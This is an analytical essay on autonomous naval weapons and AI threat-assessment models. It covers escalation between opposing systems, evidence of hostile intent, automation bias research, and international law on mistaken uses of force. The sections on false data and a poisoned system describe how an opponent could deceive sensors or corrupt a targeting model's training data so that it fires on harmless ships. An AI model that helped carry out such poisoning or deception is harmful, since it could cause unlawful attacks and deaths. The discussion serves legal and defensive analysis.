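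| The patrol boat fires at a jammer within 2 km | It may not survive long enough to wait | The first shot |

The patrol boat fired first, but its designers could say that the escort had charged at it and blinded it, while the escort's designers could say that their vessel had only shielded a ship and interrupted a radar beam. Each team might have tested its rules against an attacker and found that they worked. Neither would have seen the problem without also testing them against the other team's defensive rules.

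A simple model shows when such a loop grows. Suppose one side answers each action with one a times as strong, and the other side answers with one b times as strong. After n rounds, the strength of the exchange has changed by a factor of

(a × b)ⁿ

If both sides respond 20% more strongly each time, five rounds, each with one response per side, multiply the original action by about 6. At two seconds per response, that takes 20 seconds, less than the 50 to 100 seconds that Bertuccelli allowed a Patriot crew before it could fire. If one side instead responds at 70% of the strength of what it received, each round multiplies the action by 0.84, and after five rounds it is at about 42% of its original strength, so one side's restraint can be enough to prevent escalation. Real systems can't scale their responses this smoothly, because a missile can't be partly launched, but a designer can choose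 a weaker response, such as turning away, for the early steps.

### RAND's wargame and later exercises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research institute RAND, describes the best-known attempt to play out such a crisis, though the exercise is now mainly of historical interest. The report's lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, wrote in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the scenario was set in a future where China was the region's dominant power. In the scenario, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI-equipped and uncrewed systems.

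According to a move-by-move summary of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, the United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with limited effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port on its AI's advice, which puzzled the Americans.

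When that failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Japanese and US forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China replied with a large missile attack on their fleets, causing more casualties, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew.

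The players could have pointed to at least four events as the start of the fight: the American cyberattack, the Chinese blockade, the sinking of the cargo ship, and the sinking of the submarine, which was the only one of the four that killed anyone.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, which is risky because the settings that convey determination also make an accidental shot more likely. Judging by the foundation's summary, human misreading mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans did not understand the single-ship blockade, and people decided to sink the submarine. This was one game, and different players might have behaved differently.

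Later exercises offer mixed support. In early 2023 researchers at the think tank CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying how much AI the players believed a rival had. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy. The result is somewhat reassuring about leaders, since players kept combining diplomacy and economic pressure with other tools. But it provides little evidence about two machines meeting at sea, where the exchange may be over before leaders hear of it.

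*Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts play a game about a fictional US-China crisis. An earlier version describes an American carrier group, a crowd of Chinese militia boats and a hypothetical AI-enabled weapon. It found significant overlap between the experts' answers and those of language models playing the same game. The game tested how people and models choose between options, not how weapons behave once switched on.

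A game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution dealt more closely with how machines interact. Its scenario was a South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China both deployed large uncrewed fleets. Its main conclusion, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refuses to. Existing rules are written for crewed vessels and require, for example, a lookout. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that America would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway, and that predictable behaviour by one side still reduces accidents. The simple model above supports the second claim, provided the other side's responses are not too strong.

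### Does losing a machine make restraint easier?

There is a serious case that uncrewed craft make the sea safer. A government that loses a drone has no dead crew or captured pilot, so it can let the matter drop. RAND found that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines were exposed to attack. Players in Lin-Greenberg's war games also retaliated less for lost drones than for lost aircrews. Similarly, Trump called off the strike after Iran shot down the RQ-4. After the F-35 destroyed the Iranian drone in February 2026, the White House said that Trump still preferred diplomacy and that talks planned for that week would go ahead. The two countries were at war about a month later, but Washington had been considering strikes over Iran's nuclear programme before the shootdown.

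Drones can also produce more incidents. TWZ noted that the absence of a crew affects both how provocatively a state uses its drones and how readily others shoot them down. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a crewed aircraft has a 10% chance of starting a wider conflict and losing a drone has a 2% chance. If drones lead to eight shootdowns for every crewed one, the chance that at least one of the eight starts a conflict is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so evidence that each drone loss is less dangerous doesn't show that drones reduce the overall danger.

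Restraint may also end when people are in danger. In RAND's game, the loss of uncrewed aircraft led to an attack on a crewed submarine, and in September 2026 Iranians apparently died in the attempt to take a Saildrone. A government that does not retaliate for a loss at the time can also cite it later. The American letter that called the RQ-4 shootdown an armed attack came in January 2020, after the United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and it listed the lost drone among the reasons for killing him.

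## How does AI threat assessment change the evidence of hostile intent?

A drone has no one aboard to explain its approach, so a ship's crew has to infer hostile intent from its speed, course and signals. Some navies now use or test software trained on examples to help. It may assess intent better than a tired sailor, but it leaves an investigator with a different kind of evidence than a written rule would.

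### Written rules and learned scores

Suppose the destroyer in the invented drone case alerts its crew to any object that closes faster than 50 metres per second and does not answer IFF. A year later, an investigator could read that rule, look up the drones' speed of 60 metres per second, and see why the alert sounded. The rule may be poor, because many harmless aircraft would also meet it, but its faults are easy to see and a person chose the speed threshold.

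A learned model has no such rule to read. Engineers collect past tracks, label each as threatening or harmless, and run a training program that adjusts numbers in the model, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new track a threat score, here between 0 and 1, and the system alerts the crew if the score passes a set threshold.

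A tiny model with invented weights shows how this works:

z = −4 + 0.05 × closing speed + 2 (if there is no IFF reply) + 1.5 (if the object has just turned towards the ship)

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A silent drone flying steadily at 60 metres per second has a z of 1 and a score of 0.73. When the ship's own jamming makes it turn closer to the ship, z rises to 2.5 and the score to 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, the crew would get an alert only after the turn.

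A person can read a model this small, but real ones may have millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own. The investigator therefore has to rerun the same version of the model with the same inputs and settings. If an update the night before had cut the weight on turning from 1.5 to 1, the drone would have scored 0.88 and triggered no alert. An investigator who ran the wrong version might conclude that the crew had made up the alert.

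| | Written rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | The conditions and the numbers in them | The training examples, their labels and the threshold |
| What an investigator needs | The rule and the track data | The same model version, inputs and settings, and a computer that can run them |
| What a check can show | Which conditions set off the alert | Whether the score comes out the same, and which changes to the inputs would alter it |
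| What can ruin the check | Someone has edited the rule since | Someone has replaced the model, or kept the score but not the inputs |

The model that assesses threats can change quickly. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), the manufacturer's own account of machine learning in Aegis, describes how specialists use data from ships' missions to update the weights that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. Updates that used to take weeks or months now take days or hours, and the company wants to move the processing aboard ship so that the system learns almost in real time. The version that scored a particular track might then be gone within hours unless someone had saved a copy.

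In *The JAGMAN Cometh*, a short story by the American naval officer McGeehan, a contractor's routine maintenance accidentally restores an old version of a targeting algorithm, trained in a region where criminals hid weapons and drugs under Red Cross flags. A drone then attacks a clinic flying a Red Crescent flag. The fictional investigators know which version was running and suspect it had learned to treat such flags as a trick, but they can't confirm this because nobody can audit that part of its learning.

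An investigator can take the turn out of the drone's track, re-run the model and see whether the alert disappears. Investigators could not run the same test on a human witness such as Captain Rogers of the Vincennes to find out how much the false reports of a dive influenced him. But the re-run shows only what the model would have done, and on most ships a person still decides how to respond to the alert.

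### What an alarm is worth

Harmless traffic far outnumbered real targets for Patriot in 2003, and the same imbalance can make even a very accurate model wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 approaching tracks is a real attack, and that a model detects 99% of attacks and gives false alarms on 1% of harmless tracks. Out of 100,000 tracks:

- 100 are attacks, and the model flags 99 of them.
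- 99,900 are harmless, and the model flags 999 of them.

The model therefore raises 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are real.

After a shooting, a government could truthfully announce that "our system identified an attack" and that the system detects 99% of attacks. Many listeners would take this to mean that an attack was 99% likely, when on these figures it was 9% likely. To judge the claim, they would need to know the false-alarm rate and roughly how much harmless traffic the ship meets, which the government itself may not know. A false-alarm rate measured on a test range also may not hold in a crowded strait.

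The alarm still raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 9%, which is a good reason to call the aircraft by radio and get the gun ready. Whether that is enough to fire depends on who could die. Under the earlier formula that counts only lives, 9% is enough to fire on a drone with nobody aboard but far below the 89% needed for a ship near an airliner's route.

Other evidence can make an alarm much stronger. If intelligence reports suggest that 1 in 10 approaching tracks that day will be an attack, about 92% of the same model's alarms will be real. A second alarm from a separate sensor, such as an infrared camera with the same error rates, would raise the original 9% chance that the attack is real to about 91%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Two models that read the same faulty radar track may make the same mistake, and a government that counted them as two confirmations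 would overstate its case.

### What navies have fielded

The British and American navies have both described AI tools for threat assessment, mostly as tools that advise people. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) reports the service's first use of AI at sea, during a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. Two of its warships tested Startle, which gave alerts and recommendations to sailors watching the skies, and Sycoiea, which identified incoming missiles and advised on the best weapon to use. Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'* calls both decision aids. One sailor said he had spotted missiles faster than usual, but the navy's announcement gives no error rates.

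Britain was still gathering data to train target-recognition software in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*. Over five days at Portland Harbour, ships, vehicles and aircraft recorded camera, infrared and radar data. The government said such software should "support, not replace" human decisions.

Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reported plans to test a program called Iris on two US Navy warships in 2026. Iris helps sailors spot and track objects, predict their behaviour and assign weapons. Its maker, Rebellion Defense, gives the example of an object whose signals identify it as an airliner, but which is slow and smaller than a passenger jet. Iris would flag the mismatch for people to investigate.

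There is pressure to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in July that the acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, had signed a strategy for using data and algorithms across the service, which also sets up an "AI War Council". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which gathers and sorts targeting information for commanders, in the war against Iran. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". But Maven mainly helps commanders choose targets to attack, often with minutes or hours to spare, while a ship's crew may have seconds to defend itself.

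SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, treats AI decision support and autonomous weapons as separate categories, and none of these official accounts describes a learned model's score firing a gun by itself. Still, if a learned model labels a track "hostile" and the ship's Aegis system has an active rule to engage hostile tracks automatically, the score has in effect caused the shot. An investigator who read only the rule would find it reasonable and miss the labelling that triggered the shot.

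### How people respond to machine advice

When a person approves a shot that software recommended, the approval is good evidence of hostile intent only if the person really assessed the threat. Researchers study both automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

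In an early large experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had ten tries of 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI, though switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

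In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets wrongly switched to follow bad advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

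Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the public. These figures probably overstate their aversion. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, which gives about 524 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

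The finding that cadets are harder to mislead than the public is better supported, but the cadets were volunteers looking at pictures, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no alert.

A larger military study found aversion to AI and no sign of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when many bystanders might die, and disappeared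 when participants saw more detailed information. He warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the task and the people. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants making simulated decisions to kill reversed their identifications of threats when a robot disagreed with them at random. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of such research, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their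 real work.

Senior officers also seem selective about which AI systems they trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, showing them descriptions of AI systems with varying features. The officers reported more trust in AI when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. The survey measured only stated trust, so it doesn't show how officers act under pressure.

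These results count against the common assumption that military staff approve a computer's recommendations without question, but they may not apply to a ship under threat. An officer who refuses to approve a planned strike is usually in no immediate danger, whereas an officer on the destroyer who ignores a correct warning may be killed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, accepted the machine's classification.

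The officer may also have had less to decide than appears from the records. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software removes competing explanations before a commander sees them. If the destroyer's screen showed only "attack, 0.92" and not "possible lost link", the officer didn't reject the second explanation, because the software never showed it. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review suggestions from Lavender, a system used in Gaza. They think its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept, in which case the important human decision was where to set the threshold.

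Officers' own accounts also call for some caution. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that a commander who follows their own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who follows an AI can say they used the best tool available. After a mistaken shot, an officer therefore has a reason to exaggerate the AI's influence, and the company that built it has a reason to play it down.

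### When the data are false

An opponent who wants a ship to look like the aggressor could try to make it fire at something harmless. The opponent could deceive the ship's sensors during the encounter so that an innocent object looks dangerous, or corrupt the model's training data so that the model later misclassifies accurate data. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that biased, incomplete or adversarial data can distort a system's output unpredictably, and that many learned systems give little insight into how they produced their output.

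If the deception worked, the ship's unaltered records would show an approaching attack, while everyone else would see a warship destroy a fishing boat. The opponent might have filmed it. The ship's government could release every score and radar track and still look like the aggressor, because the records would prove only that the system had raised an alarm. Running the model again might not help, since the same false inputs give the same false score.

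To tell whether someone had deceived an AI threat assessment system, investigators would need evidence from sources the deception had not affected. If someone had deceived the radar, a camera or another ship's radar might show something different. If someone had corrupted the model's training examples, an older version might give the same track a very different threat score, but that could also happen because the older version was out of date. Proof of deception would not by itself show who was responsible.

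A government that had fired by mistake could also falsely claim that its model had been deceived, or sincerely suspect deception when the model had simply performed badly. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim without access to the model and its training data, which a navy would be very reluctant to share. How the law treats a shot fired on corrupted data is a separate question.

### The case that AI would prevent mistakes and leave better evidence

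There is a good argument that AI would have helped in several of the cases described earlier. A program that compared what the Vincennes crew said with what their system showed could have warned them that the "diving F-14" was climbing and sending a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of people rejecting a correct machine identification. That goes a little too far, because Aegis never identified the type of aircraft, but it fits the tapes better than The Forge's claim that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter.

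Aboard the Gettysburg, software could have detected that several aircraft expected back at the carrier had all failed to identify themselves, and prompted the crew to check the ship's IFF before assuming an attack. But the same kind of software could also flag a harmless aircraft with a wrongly programmed transponder as an anomaly, and the alert might make a nervous crew more suspicious of it.

The argument about evidence is perhaps stronger. Learned systems need large amounts of recorded data, which gives navies a reason to keep it. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported on DECK, a US Navy system that gathers data aboard ships to train algorithms. If a ship saved what its sensors detected, what the model received and what appeared on each screen, investigators would avoid gaps like those in the Vincennes tapes. But engineers collect data to improve models, and may discard what an investigator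 would want, such as old model weights.

The Forge objects that a lower error rate isn't enough, because the number of serious errors people fail to catch matters more. A tool that prevented nine obvious mistakes but caused one that nobody noticed might do more harm than good in a tense strait. But people without the tool also miss errors, so the fair comparison is between crews with it and crews without it.

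A navy could begin testing this by running the model on ships in busy waters, with its scores hidden from the crew, and later checking what each aircraft or boat really was. If the model gives no false alarms on n independent harmless tracks, the navy can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. The navy would therefore need about 3,000 such tracks to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, roughly half the alarms in the earlier example would be real. Measuring how many attacks the model detects would be harder, because real attacks are rare and staged ones may not resemble the next real one.

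The navy could then randomly assign crews to simulator runs with or without the tool. The scenarios should include real attacks, friendly aircraft with broken transponders, drones that turn because they have lost their link, and some cases where the tool is wrong. Counting mistaken shots and missed attacks would show whether the tool helps crews. To test the claim about evidence, the navy could give the recordings to investigators who had not seen the scenarios and ask them to work out why each crew fired. If the investigators did no better with the AI's records than without them, the claim would be wrong.

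## Does a mistaken automatic shot count as a first use of force in law?

Suppose the six drones in the invented case carried only cameras, and the destroyer's gun fired because its settings classified them as an attack. Whether the burst was an unlawful first use of force by the destroyer's state depends on whether self-defence can cover a mistake. The International Court of Justice has never decided that question.

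### The Charter's ban and its exception

Chinkin and Kaldor (2017) note in *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* that states also accept the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whatever treaties they have signed. A state may use force with the Security Council's authorisation or with the consent of the state on whose territory it acts. Otherwise it has to rely on self-defence under Article 51.

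Firing first has a limited legal effect of its own. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, the first use of armed force is prima facie evidence of aggression only if it breaches the UN Charter. Prima facie evidence is enough unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may still decide that the incident was too minor to qualify, as it might if only a few drones were lost.

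The seriousness of a use of force also affects how the other side may respond. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. On that view, destroying six camera drones could be unlawful without giving the coastal state any right to fire a missile in self-defence. The United States has long rejected this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right. By that standard, if an American destroyer's mistaken shot were an unlawful use of force, the coastal state could claim self-defence against the destroyer. Judge Bruno Simma proposed a middle position in 2003, under which a state may answer a smaller use of force with proportionate defensive measures.

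States also disagree about when the right of self-defence begins. On the strictest reading, an attack must already have happened. Other states allow force against an imminent attack and cite the American statesman Daniel Webster. After British forces destroyed the steamboat Caroline in 1837, he wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Some lawyers take a middle position, that an attack begins once the attacker has committed itself to it.

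This dispute matters less for a point-defence gun, because most lawyers would accept that an attack has begun when an explosive drone is 1.5 km from the ship and closing. The difficult case is a shot fired when there was no attack.

### Whose act the burst is

The usual rules for attributing conduct to a state come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a burst from a warship's gun counts as the state's act even if nobody pressed a button.

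A mistaken automatic shot still seems to be an act of the state even if no person chose it, because people in the state's navy bought the gun, set its criteria, put it in automatic mode and sailed it towards another state's coast. If a sailor's act counts as the state's even when he disobeys orders, it is hard to see why a software fault should change that. The "responsibility gap" that people associate with autonomous weapons mainly concerns individual criminal guilt, where a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person intended or knew.

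By contrast, the use of a militia's drones or a company's boat counts as a state's conduct mainly if the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation.

### Two views of an honest mistake

On one view, a state is liable for a mistaken shot however careful it was:

1. Article 2(4) bans force without asking what the state believed.
2. Article 51 makes an exception if an armed attack "occurs", which is a fact and not a belief.
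3. The 2001 articles excuse a "lawful measure of self-defence", which again seems to require a real attack, and they contain no general excuse for mistakes.
4. If nobody was attacking, the exception does not apply and the shot was unlawful.

The opposing view excuses some mistakes:

1. A state under threat has to act before it can be certain.
2. A right of self-defence that covered only correct guesses would be of little use to a crew with seconds to decide.
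3. The law should therefore judge the decision on the information available at the time.
4. If the belief in an attack was honest and a reasonable observer would have shared it, the state has done nothing wrong.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has probably examined the question most closely. He considered it in 2020, after Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran said its operators had mistaken the plane for a hostile target. He recognises that one can read Article 51 as requiring a real attack, but tentatively favours a limited excuse for an "honest and objectively reasonable" mistake. The excuse would cover immediate defensive reactions that meet Webster's test, so it would not help a government that had days to plan a strike. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly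 judges a claim of self-defence by what the state could reasonably have known when it acted.

The Dogger Bank incident of 1904 gives supporters of strict liability a precedent, but a weaker one than RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) suggests. In the North Sea, a Russian fleet fired on British trawlers it mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. The article notes that an international commission found the firing unjustifiable even though it did not find the Russian commander negligent, and treats this as an example of absolute liability. But the commission was investigating events four decades before the UN Charter existed, and by "unjustifiable" it may have meant that the Russians had no good reason to think the trawlers were torpedo boats.

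The better argument for strict liability is that the navy should bear the loss. The owners of six harmless drones did nothing wrong, and the navy that chose to use an automatic gun is better able to prevent mistakes and pay for them. But beyond requiring compensation, a finding that a state used force unlawfully gives the other side a grievance and perhaps a claim to self-defence, and it would give an enemy a reason to trick a ship into firing.

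Calling a reasonable mistake "excused" also doesn't settle whether the destroyer's shot was lawful. If it was, the coastal battery has no unlawful attack to resist. But if the mistake only excuses the ship's state from blame, the shot was still the first unlawful use of force, and the battery may be entitled to respond. The battery's crew may also have made a reasonable mistake about what the ship was doing, in which case each state could have a valid excuse and possibly neither would be legally to blame for starting the fight.

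Regojo Montero (2022), in *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft*, proposes a compromise in which a reasonable mistake reduces the reparations a state owes but not its responsibility. Its advantage is that the victims of a careful navy still receive an acknowledgement that it wronged them. However, the battery's commander could not use it to determine whether it was lawful to launch.

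### What states said in 1988

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, governments could say which view they held. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1988) contains the two main speeches. Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, argued that Article 51 allows force only in response to a prior armed attack, and that the airliner could not have launched one. He denied that the shooting was an accident, but said that an accident would reduce the burden only on the officers in the Gulf and would double the responsibility of the leaders who had given them such broad instructions. That argument would be stronger for an automatic gun, since its instructions almost entirely determine when it fires.

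Vice-President George Bush replied that the ship had acted in self-defence, because the information available to Captain Rogers indicated that a hostile military aircraft was approaching. He offered the families compensation as a humanitarian gesture, "not as a matter of legal obligation". His argument is close to the second view of mistake, although he did not discuss whether the captain's belief was reasonable or the legal consequences if it was wrong.

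Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, cites Milanovic for the point that Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, West Germany and Brazil seemed to agree with the United States. The speeches that six of them gave the next day, in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1988), offer only weak support:

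| State | What its representative said |
|---|---|
| Britain | Naval forces in the Gulf may exercise self-defence under Article 51, but the Council should await the investigations |
| Italy | The crew made a tragic error, but they destroyed an airliner that had no hostile intent |
| France | The world could not judge what seemed to be a tragic error until an inquiry had reported |
| Argentina | Investigators should clarify the events and establish who was responsible |
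| Japan and West Germany | Both regretted the deaths, called for an investigation and noted the American offer of compensation |

None of these speakers said that a reasonable mistake makes force lawful. They may have meant to leave room for that argument, or they may have wanted to avoid condemning an ally. Other members were more critical. The Soviet representative rejected the self-defence argument outright, China spoke of America's "unshirkable responsibility", and Yugoslavia, which had lost six citizens, called the shootdown a breach of international law. Nepal said that its outrage had softened as the shootdown came to look more like a mistake, but that it would still have preferred full compensation and an unqualified apology.

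Zambia made the remark that bears most directly on automatic weapons. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Twentieth Meeting* (1988), its representative answered the claim that the crew must have fired deliberately by saying that electronic malfunction and human error were both "foreseeable in air defence". But if such errors are foreseeable, a state can hardly call one an unavoidable surprise, and people can fairly ask what it did to prevent them.

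In *Security Council resolution 616 (1988)* of 20 July, the Council expressed distress and stressed the need for a full explanation of the facts, but did not decide whether the shot was lawful. The United States continued to argue self-defence before the International Court of Justice, as Iran noted in its written observations, but the two governments settled before the court ruled.

Even if the law excuses reasonable mistakes, this one may not have qualified. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, a legal study of the case, says that the official inquiries attributed the shootdown to a reasonable mistake. That is easier to accept if the test covers only what Rogers had heard. The mistake seems much less reasonable if the test covers all the information available on the ship, because Aegis had the airliner's height and civilian code right. If a gun fired in automatic mode, an investigator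 would have to judge the equipment and the people who prepared it.

### A flawed system

Deeks has tried to work out what that judgement would involve. She tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, and tests this on three hypothetical accidents. In each, State A has deployed armed autonomous submarines that are set to fire missiles if they detect an actual or imminent attack.

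In the first accident, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's territorial waters. State A's submarines misread this as an imminent attack and sink them. Under strict liability, State A has clearly broken the law. Under Deeks's test, the answer depends on whether State A had acted as a reasonable state would, by training the system on enough good data, testing it in realistic conditions, reviewing its legality, and making sure it used no more force than necessary. Deeks puts the burden of proving this on State A because it fired. Even if State A proved it, it might still have to pay for the damage, and it should withdraw the submarines and retest them.

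She would also expect extra checks, such as requiring very high confidence in the system's performance, hiring friendly hackers to attack it, and testing it against a simulated opponent. In case governments think that reasonableness does not require these checks, she proposes a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that does. She borrows the idea from areas of law in which states restrict a hazard before scientists fully understand it.

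But this stretches the excuse Milanovic had in mind. He was thinking of people with no time to deliberate, whereas State A had years to design and test its submarines. A ship's gun falls between these cases. Its crew also set it up in advance, but because a missile might leave them no time later, and they are aboard the ship it protects. A court might reasonably give the destroyer more latitude than a submarine that patrols alone for months.

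Another difficulty is hindsight. Deeks thinks robust testing should have prevented the sinking, but if every accident shows that the testing was inadequate, her standard becomes strict liability in practice. It could also require a very large number of tests. As with the threat-assessment model, 3,000 independent trials without a mistake would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the submarines then met 5,000 harmless ships a year, they could still average almost five wrongful attacks a year. To be equally confident of fewer than one wrongful attack in 20 years, State A would need about 300,000 trials without a mistake, nearly all of them simulated. A court would have to decide how many trials were enough, and no existing rule sets a number.

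### A poisoned system

In the second accident, State B secretly corrupts the data that State A uses to train its submarines. The submarines mistake a State C-flagged cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for an attacking warship, and fire at it and at a naval centre on State C's territory.

Deeks thinks State A's responsibility depends largely on when State B corrupted the data. If this happened before State A tested the system, State A is probably responsible, provided that reasonable security would have kept the intruder out and reasonable tests would have revealed the damage. If State B broke in after the tests, State A might plead force majeure. This legal excuse applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond a state's control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state loses the excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. Some lawyers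 would let State A use it, while others would say that anyone who deploys such a system should expect hackers.

The sceptics seem to have the better argument. State A could have met its obligation by keeping the submarines in port or requiring a person to approve each launch, so it is hard to call compliance impossible. Readily accepting the plea would also reward false claims of hacking. Deeks partly addresses this by suggesting that State A contact State C at once and perhaps give it access to forensic evidence, which should show State C that it has no need to hit back. But State A would then have to give details of a secret weapon, within hours, to a government that had just lost a cruise ship.

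State B arguably caused the attack without firing anything, but few lawyers would call corrupting data a use of force in itself. Deeks thinks the case against State B is stronger if State B could foresee that the submarines might launch missiles. Otherwise, it has probably broken only the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. If investigators never discovered the intrusion, they would conclude that State A started the fight, and the evidence they had would support that conclusion.

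### Two systems that provoke each other

The last accident Deeks describes resembles the earlier example of the two uncrewed boats. State A's submarines approach State B's just outside State A's territorial waters and use sonar to study them. State B's submarines jam the sonar. State A's submarines treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and State B's submarines respond by sinking State A's.

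Deeks doubts that State A acted reasonably in making jamming a trigger for warning shots, since jamming is not very threatening. She finds State B harder to judge. It had some reason to treat shots fired near its submarines as hostile, but no lives were at risk aboard them. Force majeure might have excused both states in 2015, when such encounters were rare. With so many uncrewed craft now at sea, she thinks both should have foreseen the escalation and therefore acted unreasonably.

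This is sensible advice for designers, but it does not identify the first unlawful use of force. Poor design does not in itself breach Article 2(4), which prohibits the threat or use of force. If warning shots are not force, as the American handbook maintains, State B's missiles were the first use of force, even though State A's rules did more to cause the fight. If warning shots do count as force, State A used force first.

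State A could also object that it could not test its submarines against rules that State B kept secret. But it could have tested them against a range of plausible opponents, including ones that jam and ones that shoot back, and raised the threshold for firing wherever the encounters escalated. A system that waits longer to fire is easier to destroy. That risk is fairly minor for a submarine with nobody aboard but much more serious for a crewed frigate, as the attack on the Stark showed.

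### What the United States could not prove in Oil Platforms

All of this assumes that someone can establish the facts, which can be hard for a state that claims self-defence, as the Oil Platforms case shows. According to the International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, an American-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, near Kuwait on 16 October 1987. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil installations three days later. On 14 April 1988 the American warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine near Bahrain, and the United States attacked two more oil complexes on 18 April. The National Iranian Oil Company owned the installations and operated them commercially (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, 2018).

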